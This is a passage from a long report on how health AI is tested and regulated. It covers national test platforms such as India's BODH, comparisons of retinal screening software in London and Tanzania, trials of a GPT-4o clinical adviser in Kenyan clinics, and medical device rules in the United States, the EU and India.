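The discounted licences for CAD4TB and Genki that the Clinton Health Access Initiative announced in July 2026 cover installation, training, maintenance and updates. One option is a three-year licence for $7,500. The announcement does not mention local validation or help with choosing a threshold, although the training might include some advice on this. The Xpert tests for a full study at 2% prevalence would cost about 12 times as much as the three-year licence.

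The discount could pay for a smaller check. A programme that used to pay $7,000 a year for a licence for each X-ray machine would save at least $4,150 per machine, enough for about 320 Xpert tests. With two machines, it could test 500 people with low scores and have money left over. But many programmes' licences have expired, and some may struggle to renew them even at the lower price because of cuts in donor funding.

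## National test platforms and public registries

A national agency could run tests too large for a single project like the one in Manila, and share the results with every hospital. Several countries are trying to set this up, but they use words such as "registry", "platform" and "network" for arrangements that do quite different things.

A registry lists models, usually with information their developers supplied. A hospital can compare the listed training patients and machines with its own and may spot a population shift, but it can't tell from the comparison how much accuracy the model would lose.

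A test platform runs models on patient data that the models' developers cannot see. It can measure how much worse a model performs with different patients, equipment or laboratory methods, as long as the stored data include them.

A reporting network collects results and complaints from hospitals that already use a model. It can reveal problems that a test on stored data would miss, such as slow uploads, ignored alerts and updates that change the scores. But someone has to notice and report each problem, and hospitals seldom learn that a model has wrongly cleared an ill patient. HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, began building such a network among national regulators in 2025, with Britain's regulator as the first member.

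### Eight retinal products on London's photographs

The most complete national test so far comes from England, where trained graders read more than 12 million retinal photographs a year for the diabetic eye screening programme. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) examined whether software could screen the photographs first, clear the low-risk patients and leave the rest to human graders.

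The organizers invited 25 companies whose products had or might have had the required European safety mark, and gave them 15 months to submit their software. Eight took part. Google, whose eye model did well in Thailand and India, did not, and neither did VUNO, which had also declined the South African tuberculosis comparison.

The researchers ran all eight products on a secure server, using about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The companies could not see the human grades, and the researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products. They also report that nobody had used these images to train the software. That assurance matters most for NEC, one of the eight companies, because it also makes the software that stores the London programme's images.

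| Final human grade | Share of visits flagged, lowest to highest product |
|---|---|
| Proliferative retinopathy | 95.8% to 99.5% |
| Moderate to severe retinopathy | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| Milder retinopathy with referable disease at the centre of the retina | 79.5% to 98.3% |
| All referable disease | 83.7% to 98.7% |
| No visible retinopathy | 4.3% to 61.4% |

The programme expects its human graders to catch more than 85% of referable disease, and the weakest product fell just short of that. The products differed most in their false alarms. Of 1,000 people with healthy eyes, one product would send 43 to a human grader and another would send 614, so the second would save graders much less work.

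Any photograph that the software could not read counted as flagged, so a product could not improve its sensitivity by rejecting difficult images, which had been possible in the first Thai test of Google's model.

The reference standard was less strict. Senior graders checked every image in which the first grader saw retinopathy, but only 10% of those in which the first grader saw none. If the first grader missed a case and nobody rechecked it, the eye counted as healthy, and a correct flag from the software counted as a false alarm. This makes the software look slightly worse compared with the human graders than it really is.

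### Results by ethnic group

London's patients were diverse enough for a useful comparison of ethnic groups. The data included about 78,000 visits by south Asian patients, 64,000 by white patients and 34,000 by Black patients. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed 200,000 visits in total to measure detection of proliferative retinopathy with similar precision in all three groups. Few developers could collect a sample that large for one subgroup test.

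For the two most serious grades of retinopathy, every product's sensitivity was largely consistent across ethnic groups, ages, sexes and levels of local deprivation. The human graders were fairly consistent too. In a larger set of London cases from 2014 to 2022, first-stage graders caught 95.9% of proliferative cases in white patients, 97.1% in Black patients and 96.8% in south Asian patients. Their weakest result was 91.7%, for people aged 75 and over.

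False positive rates varied much more between subgroups. Within a single product, the rate for healthy eyes differed between subgroups by 0.5 to 44 percentage points. That range includes comparisons by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, so the widest gap was not necessarily between ethnic groups.

Rudnicka and colleagues describe the products' performance as equitable. That description is fair for serious disease but generous for false alarms. A false alarm in London takes up a little of a grader's time, but in a clinic with no graders, the patient could lose a day's wages and have to make a long journey. A gap of 44 points would be hard to defend there.

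### Four products in Tanzania

A ministry in East Africa would still need to know how these products perform on its own patients. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes the first head-to-head test of commercial retinal products in an African population. The researchers used 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro. They tested four products, all of which except SELENA+ had also been in the London test.

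More than half of the people in the sample (379) had referable disease, a far higher proportion than most screening programmes would find. The last two columns of the table apply each product's error rates to 1,000 people, 10% of whom have referable disease.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI | 93.7% | 70.3% | 6 | 267 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 8 | 244 |
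| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 11 | 209 |
| OphtAI | 83.9% | 79.0% | 16 | 189 |

A programme that chose Medios AI over OphtAI would find about ten more cases and raise 78 more false alarms, or roughly eight unnecessary referrals for each extra case found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far away the eye hospital is and how many patients it can see.

SELENA+ missed one of the 93 proliferative cases, and the other three products missed none. Poor photographs explain much of the shortfall in the table, because sensitivity rose to between 91.2% and 96.6% when the researchers excluded images that human graders considered ungradable.

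The study was too small to show which product was best, but it compared features that matter to clinics. Medios AI works offline as standard, and SELENA+ can be supplied that way, so neither has to rely on the kind of internet connection that delayed patients in Thailand.

### How India's BODH platform is meant to work

India's Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH) is meant to be a permanent platform for testing many kinds of health AI. ThePrint reports that the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and the National Health Authority, the agency behind India's digital health records, signed an agreement in September 2024 to build it. The health minister launched it at a summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, according to BioSpectrum India's *Health Ministry announces two landmark initiatives at India AI Summit* (2026).

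IndiaMedToday's *Union Health Minister launches SAHI and BODH to anchor safe AI use* (2026) describes a platform that takes a developer's algorithm and runs it on anonymised patient data. The data stay with the hospitals that contributed them, and the developer never sees them. Engineers call this a federated system because the model is sent to the data. Hospitals are to receive incentives for taking part.

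The platform is also meant for training. In Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*, IIT Kanpur's director says developers can train models at the hospitals and get back only the adjusted weights. He also mentions "central private test sets". Models may be trained at the hospitals and scored on a separate central collection, but the launch reports don't explain this. They also don't name the hospitals, give the number of patients or say who decides the correct diagnosis.

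IIT Kanpur (2026) held a trial run in January, apparently on the same platform before it had its present name. It drew 374 registrations from individuals and teams. Participants built models to estimate bone age, detect cataracts or detect diabetic retinopathy, and the organisers scored them against hidden "Golden Datasets". The entrants with the most accurate models shared 1.2 million rupees. This suggests that the platform can receive and rank models. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how well the models worked or whether the ranking would hold in a clinic.

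### Official claims and published results

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a BODH result for a named product. In May, Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) quoted the head of the National Health Authority, Sunil Kumar Barnwal, as saying that India was among the first countries in the Global South with such a platform, but it also described the platform as still "being developed". In July, IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, noted that there were no figures on how many tools BODH had validated.

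Nisheeth Srivastava, who guided BODH's development at IIT Kanpur, expects it to replace randomised controlled trials as the default way for outsiders to audit health AI, in India and globally, according to Millennium Post. It could not do the same job, because a test on stored data compares a tool's answers with recorded diagnoses, while a randomised trial compares what happens to patients with and without the tool. Google's eye model would have passed a BODH test in Thailand, but the test would not have shown the queues nurses faced as patients waited for uploads.

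BODH could supply some, but not all, of the evidence that India's own policy calls for. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), known as SAHI and released at the same summit, says that higher-risk tools should go through prospective testing. It also calls for subgroup results, a comparison with current best practice and monitoring after launch.

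Even simple official figures need checking. SAHI says more than 282 million online consultations have used diagnoses suggested by AI since April 2023. IMPRI, citing the same ministry, gives 282 million as the total number of consultations on the government's telemedicine service and says AI assisted with about 12 million of them. If IMPRI is right, SAHI overstates the use of AI more than twentyfold.

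A retinal product would be a sensible choice for BODH's first public report. IMPRI reports that India's MadhuNetrAI software had screened over 7,100 people for diabetic retinopathy at 38 health centres. BODH has also held a retinal contest, and it could copy the format of the tests in London and Tanzania.

### Whether developers have to use BODH

The government's account of BODH includes no requirement that developers use it. The Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) describes the platform as a way to test tools before large-scale use and calls SAHI "recommendatory". India's medical device rules are separate.

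SAHI recommends that compliance with agreed standards determine whether a tool may enter or stay in the health system. If the government adopted that recommendation and used BODH to check compliance, a poor score could keep a tool out of public hospitals.

The National Health Authority could act sooner by requiring a BODH score for the tools it buys. Rediff reports that the public insurance scheme handles nearly 40,000 claims a day and that officials want the platform to improve the use of AI in processing them. The authority would both test and use those tools, so it would have a good reason to test them carefully but also an interest in showing that its own projects work. If it published the full results, outsiders could judge them.

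### One score for a varied country

Barnwal argues that models trained on foreign data may fail in India because diseases, patients and medical practice differ. The same argument applies within India. Ashoka University's *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat* describes a chest X-ray system that a private hospital in South Delhi spent two years building. The system was 95% accurate on the hospital's own test data but, as the title suggests, that figure was a poor guide to its performance in Sonipat, a smaller city nearby.

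SAHI recommends that datasets cover diverse care settings, not just a few well-equipped facilities. This will be difficult because hospitals can only contribute records that they keep in a usable digital form. IMPRI suspects that the most digitally connected patients will be overrepresented. IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* proposes an exchange in which developers bid for health records and patients sell access to them. This could add to the problem, because patients who choose to sell may differ from those who don't.

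Even with a large dataset, a single overall score can hide a model's poor performance at one hospital. Suppose nine city hospitals each contribute 100 patients with a disease and a district hospital contributes 20. If a model catches 90% of cases at each city hospital but only 50% at the district hospital, its overall sensitivity is still 89%.

If the platform published a score for each hospital, the district's 10 out of 20 would stand out. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, but even 73% is well below 90%. A federated system is well suited to reporting scores by hospital because each hospital's data are already separate.

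### Leaks, repeated attempts and old data

Using one platform for both training and testing risks leaking information from the training data into the test. If a developer trains a model on some of a hospital's patients and the platform then tests it on others from the same hospital, the model may do well because it has learned that hospital's practices. The result would be weak evidence of how the model performs at other hospitals. The safest arrangement is to reserve some hospitals entirely for testing.

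A developer could also use the scores to pick the best of many versions of a model. Suppose it submits 20 versions that each truly catch 85% of cases, and the test set has 100 people with the disease. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would be about 91% by luck alone. Real versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller but still misleading. Ang reports in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that IIT Kanpur planned a database that guards against this kind of statistical dredging. Limiting the number of attempts and publishing every score would also help.

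Test data also go out of date. The London photographs were about three to five years old when the results came out, and by then a health service might have been buying newer versions of the software. IndiaMedToday says that BODH's incentives should bring in a steady supply of new data. That would be an improvement on a one-off study, but scores from March and October would then come from different patients. To compare them fairly, the platform would have to rerun the older models on the new data.

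Rudnicka hopes to turn the London system into a national service. In Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, she describes central infrastructure that would host approved algorithms, analyse photographs uploaded by screening centres and return the results to patients' records. The same system could test each software update against human grades of recent images before any centre used it.

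### Companies that stay away

Many companies did not take part in the retinal tests, as some had not with the tuberculosis software. The London test invited 25 companies, and 17 did not join. In Tanzania, the researchers started with 26 systems, but only four met the study's criteria and had makers who agreed to take part and be named. The International Centre for Eye Health reports that several developers declined or didn't reply.

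Companies that expect a bad result have the most reason to avoid testing, so the published scores may well overstate how well products on the market perform overall. Large buyers can change this by requiring testing. If England's screening programme bought only products that had been through its test, few companies that wanted its business would refuse to take part.

### Assurance laboratories in the United States

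American hospitals buy software separately, so no single buyer has that power. The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, hoped to make up for this with a network of "assurance laboratories", which would test models for developers and hospitals and help to monitor them in use. Several of the coalition's leaders and two federal health officials set out the plan in the medical journal JAMA in January 2024. The coalition is not connected to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which has the same initials and negotiated the tuberculosis software prices.

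Michael Pencina co-wrote the article and, before it, the 2023 letter in favour of recurring tests at every site. The two positions are compatible, because a laboratory with data from many hospitals could reject weak models early, and each hospital could then check the remaining models on its own patients.

The main objection was that the laboratories' hosts could end up judging their competitors. The most likely hosts were large academic hospitals, many of which build AI models or work with companies that do. Small companies might also struggle to pay for the tests, while large ones helped to write the standards. Republican members of Congress raised concerns of this kind in 2024, and in 2025 health officials in the Trump administration publicly criticised the coalition. The network therefore lacked the government support its proponents had wanted.

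The conflict of interest is real but can be managed. Rules could bar hospitals from testing products in which they have a financial stake, and laboratories could publish their methods and every result. Using researchers with no stake in the products, as in London, is simpler, but it would be hard to find enough such groups to test every kind of model.

The coalition also produced a model card, a standard form on which developers describe a model's intended use, training data, test results and known risks. Collecting the cards in one place creates a registry, which costs much less than a laboratory. A hospital could learn from it that nobody has tested a model on patients like its own. But the developer fills in the card, so the hospital still has to decide whether to believe it.

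### Who pays

The National Health Service's Transformation Directorate and two charities, the Health Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, paid for the London test, so the companies did not pay for their own assessment.

India's funding arrangements are less clear. IMPRI found no identified budget or funding source for SAHI's 32 recommendations. The ministry acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation and India's Koita Foundation in preparing the strategy, but this support does not commit them to paying for years of testing.

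IIT Kanpur promotes BODH as a low-cost way to test models, and running one more model on an existing dataset should be cheap. Most of the expense comes from obtaining reliable diagnoses. In London, 40 graders were already reading photographs for patients' care, so the researchers could reuse their work. Many of the hospitals that BODH most needs, such as small rural ones, have no such gradings, and someone would have to pay experts to create them.

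A country without a screening archive could start with a study like the Tanzanian one. Its 2,068 photographs were enough to show large differences between products, and graders from the English programme supplied the reference standard outside the clinic's normal workload. Testing products on a few hundred patients from each of several regions would cost far less than a national platform, and the ministry could have results before its next purchase.

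## Language models as clinical advisers in lower-income countries

The researchers in Tanzania could compare four retinal products because all four answered the same question about the same kind of image. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, instead replies to whatever the user types, so one clinic may use it to check a baby's antibiotic dose and another to ask about an adult's chest pain. No single group of test patients represents all these uses.

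The input to a language model is also harder to control. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics whose staff could ask OpenAI's GPT-4o model for advice, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The model once interpreted "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

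A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four fast models on the same 1,089 medical exam questions in seven languages. Compared with English, accuracy fell by 2 to 7 percentage points in German and by 20 to 39 points in Yoruba, a West African language, with one model dropping from 93% to 54%. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English and still scored above local clinicians. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so a ministry can't rely on either to predict how a model will perform in its own language.

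Evaluators can compare an X-ray score with a laboratory culture, but they usually need doctors to judge a paragraph of advice, and doctors disagree. In the main Kenyan study, pairs of doctors who read the same visit record agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only slightly more often than expected by chance (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Finally, the models change every few months. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues tested a GPT-6 model in October 2026, while the Kenyan evidence on patient care is about GPT-4o.

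### Exam questions from sixteen countries

One response is to write local exams. In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. They told clinicians to use African sources and avoid American exam-preparation material, and limited each contributor to 300 questions. Two-thirds of the questions are ones a patient might ask, which contributors wrote in response to prompts about common local complaints. The 3,910 multiple-choice questions from medical professors are the easiest to score.

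Of the 30 models tested in 2024, GPT-4o did best on the professors' questions, answering 79% correctly. It scored almost nine percentage points higher on questions in the style of the American licensing exam. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was between five and six points.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models scored lower on the African questions than on the American ones because they knew less about African medicine. They did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on those that did not, perhaps because trainees had written most of them and made them easier. One sample question, about a woman with HIV and muscle weakness, could appear in an American exam unchanged. The American questions had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training, which would widen the gap regardless of what they knew about African medicine.

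These scores are out of date. By August 2025, the best model compared in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) answered 85.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In October 2026, the four fast models that Yang, Vrettos and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 on AfriMed-QA and 0.92 to 0.99 on the American questions. An AUROC is not comparable with a percentage of correct answers, but the ranges for the two question sets overlap, and larger models would probably do better. The gap in English exam knowledge therefore seems to have narrowed. Some of the improvement may be because AfriMed-QA has been public since 2024.

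A ministry could learn little from even a perfect exam score about what happens when a model is used in a clinic. An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, but clinic staff have to ask the patient for those facts, write them down, read the model's advice and have the recommended drug in stock.

### Forty thousand visits in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private, low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda and its electronic records supplier built a tool called AI Consult. When a clinician finishes a section of the notes, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must open a red alert before continuing, but can ignore the advice.

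*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to the AI tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had access to the tool.

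The table covers the main study period, from March onwards. The error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the numbers of avoided errors that Korom and colleagues report.

| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
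| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

With the tool, one fewer visit in every 14 had a treatment error. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

Penda had adapted the tool extensively to its clinics. The standing instructions sent to GPT-4o with each patient's notes described Kenyan disease patterns, summarised local guidelines and gave examples of problems that deserved a red alert. Staff adjusted these instructions when the tool asked for tests the clinics did not have. They also watched clinicians at work and found that replies arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

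During the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant. In March, Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group where the tool ran silently. The larger effect after March suggests that the coaching mattered, but the software had also improved, and the study cannot separate their effects. No one tested the tool without its Kenyan instructions. A hospital that bought access to GPT-4o alone would have no good reason to expect Penda's results.

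OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Most of the authors were from OpenAI and Penda. The blinding limits how much this could have biased the ratings. A bigger problem is that the doctors saw only the written record. They could not tell a clinician who asked the right question but did not write it down from one who never asked, and notes in the AI group were about a fifth longer by the end of the study.

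### The follow-up trial

Many of the researchers who had reviewed the Kenyan records then tested AI Consult's effect on patient outcomes. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

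The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

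The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, so if its patients did worse for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is sensible, but the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then is not statistically significant, so the evidence for it is weak.

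The trial rules out a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, using the standard formula and their allowance for patients sharing a clinician.

The tool again improved the records. In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% higher in the AI group. The tool did not clearly change whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics or whether people with high blood pressure started treatment. This may be partly because clinicians often did not follow its advice. The panel considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed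 only a fifth of them.

The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of building the tool or coaching staff.

### Better notes or better care

A Nigerian study tested directly whether better notes mean better decisions. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, worked with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. (An early software error spoiled the blinding, so the ratings come from 491 patients.)

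The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests supported the examining doctors' view. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

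Health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that matched the doctor's plan. This is a serious problem for any tool whose safety depends on clinicians rejecting bad advice.

The Kano study suggests that part of Penda's fall in errors may have been better paperwork. It does not show that the fall was an illusion, because it used a different tool from Penda's, with less experienced staff. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to avoid the paperwork problem in Rwanda by recording real consultations, so that the model's advice would depend on what patients said and not only on what health workers wrote down.

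### Who could test the advice

One company usually makes and sells the whole product for X-ray software, but the work on this tool was divided. OpenAI made the model, while Penda and its records supplier wrote the instructions, set the alert levels and decided when the tool would interrupt. Penda also ran the clinics, but a smaller clinic would probably buy its tool from a separate company.

The model's maker can easily repeat exams in dozens of languages before each release. OpenAI reports that its models' score on HealthBench, its own health test, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. But a maker cannot test every tool that other companies build on its models, and in the Penda study, results depended heavily on choices made in Nairobi.

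The company that builds the tool can see every reply and change the instructions the same day, but it may judge the tool's safety too generously. Penda audited 99 replies from an early version of AI Consult and found nothing unsafe. In an independent review of 1,469 records from that version, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), even though 99% of the replies agreed with local guidelines. If Penda's reviewers had applied the same standard to similar replies, the chance of finding no harmful ones among 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. Clinicians had adopted at least part of the potentially harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

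Only the clinics can find out whether the advice reaches the clinician in time. Early in the Penda study, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts. Staff could not tell whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were not yet appearing reliably. No exam-style test of the model would have found this fault. But few public clinics could match Penda's data team and long history of quality checks.

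National bodies have started to build tests from their own guidelines. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes one that members of the Kenya Medical Association helped to develop. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), doctors compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases. A national body could rerun such tests for every new model and keep some questions secret.

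Narrowing a model's task would make it easier to evaluate. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) tried an assistant for newborn care in two Kenyan public facilities, in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. The tool serves one group of patients and follows one national protocol, so evaluators can define a wrong answer much more easily than for a general adviser.

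### When the model changes

Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced with any other model. After a replacement, the trial's result would describe a different system from the one in use. The new model would probably have more medical knowledge, but it might respond differently to the same instructions and raise more red alerts, which clinicians might then ignore. Updates to X-ray software carry a similar risk, because settings chosen for the old version can be wrong for a better one.

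Repeating the trial for each new model is not realistic. At the trial's enrolment rate, recruiting 32,000 patients would take about nine months, and by then there would probably be another model. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result is a snapshot.

A smaller check is feasible. The researchers plan to release the anonymised notes, the model's advice and the doctors' ratings for the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed. Penda and its records supplier also offer outside testers a working copy of the system for $700 plus up to $500 a month. A national body could run a new model on 500 of the reviewed visits and pay Kenyan doctors to look for harmful advice. If 8% of visits truly involved harmful advice, it could measure that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Penda could meanwhile run the new model in its clinics for a week without showing clinicians the output, and count the red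 alerts.

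## What regulators require, and from whom

Most of the tests described so far were voluntary. Michigan's researchers chose to check Epic's sepsis model, and MSF chose to adjust its threshold in Manila. Medical device law determines what developers and hospitals have to do, and it differs between countries and has changed a good deal since 2024.

Suppose an American company makes software that flags signs of pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays. It has tested the software at three American hospitals on 300 patients, about the median sample size for AI devices cleared by the FDA. The company wants to sell it first in the United States, then in the European Union, India and South Africa.

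### United States

Most AI devices enter the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a developer shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's fullest account of what it wants from AI developers is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. It recommends test data that represent the American patients the device is meant for, results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and race, and a description of how the developer will monitor performance after release.

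These recommendations are not binding. In a later agenda, FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance. The binding duty after release is narrower. A company must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. If the software misses a case of pneumonia and nobody traces the delay back to it, the company has nothing to report.

A final rule from ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, requires companies that sell certified electronic record systems to provide details about any predictive model they supply as part of those systems. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the office calls these the "AI model card" requirements. They cover whether anyone has validated the model on outside data and who did it, but a company can answer that this information is not available. The rule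 would not cover the pneumonia software if a hospital bought it separately from its record system.

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, published in December 2025, proposed removing these requirements entirely. The office still described this as a proposal in August 2026.

Hospitals that receive federal money have their own duty under section 92.210 of a federal anti-discrimination rule (Federal Register, 2024). Since 1 May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A federal court in Tennessee struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the federal health department (HHS, 2026) confirmed on 2 June that the rest remains in force. It is unclear how far the department will enforce it. Before the 2025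 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that the department's intentions had become less clear.

The duty to identify tools is easier to apply to a risk score that includes race as an input than to an X-ray model. The pneumonia software's only input is an image, so a hospital could reasonably leave it off the list, even though models can infer race from X-rays. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital that never compared results between groups would not know whether the software worked less well for some of them.

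### European Union

The company needs a CE mark under the EU's Medical Device Regulation to sell in the EU, even if it already has FDA clearance. For software that informs diagnoses, an independent certifier called a notified body has to review the evidence.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. As far as the intended purpose requires, they must also take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use.

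That phrase comes close to a legal definition of population shift. A company with only American data, for example, would have to add European data or explain why American patients, X-ray machines and referral habits are close enough to those in Romanian hospitals. But Article 10 sets no sample size and does not require data from each member state, so a company might satisfy it for the whole EU with data from patients in Germany and Spain.

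In the Act's terms, the company is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". The provider is responsible for the data, the system's accuracy and monitoring after sale. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks. A hospital that controls the input data must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Running the adult software on children's X-rays would break this rule. But Article 26 does not require the hospital to measure the software's sensitivity on its own patients.

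A hospital that adapts a model to its own patients can take on more legal responsibility. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Choosing a threshold within the range given in the instructions should not make a hospital a provider. Retraining the model on local patients, as Yang and colleagues did in Vietnam, might well count as a substantial modification, and few hospitals could then meet all of a provider's duties.

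None of these duties applies to the pneumonia software yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, a year later than first planned. The Act generally exempts systems already on sale when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, so companies have some reason to start selling before then.

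The same law may make subgroup testing easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers need sensitive personal data to compare results between ethnic groups.

### India

In India, the company might not need a clinical investigation, because it already has American clearance. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO) enforces the Medical Devices Rules, 2017. Under rule 36(3), in the version online in May 2025, a device can get an import licence without a clinical investigation if it has a free sale certificate from Australia, Canada, Japan, an EU country, the United Kingdom or the United States. The certificate confirms that the company can sell the device in that country.

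A South Korean company without such a certificate, for example, would need a clinical investigation in India if its device were in one of the two higher risk classes. The rule is based on which country approved the device, not on how closely the test patients resembled Indian patients.

Rule 63 is stricter, but it covers only devices with no "predicate", meaning a similar device already approved in India. CDSCO can waive the requirement for clinical investigation results if the device has been on sale for at least two years in one of five listed countries, including the United States. The company must also promise a study after launch, and there must be no evidence or "theoretical possibility" of a difference in the Indian population. Hardly any AI model could meet that last condition if it were read literally. Rule 63 probably wouldn't apply to the pneumonia software, because Indian companies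 already sell software that reads chest X-rays.

CDSCO has since asked for more in its *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), which came out with a circular dated 21 July, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). A company that trained or validated its model abroad must now justify why the model is suitable for Indian clinical settings, disclose where its data came from, and provide evidence on bias in groups relevant to India. CDSCO also wants usability tests to reflect Indian workflows, including language, staff training and infrastructure limits. A good test of this kind might have caught the slow uploads in Thailand.

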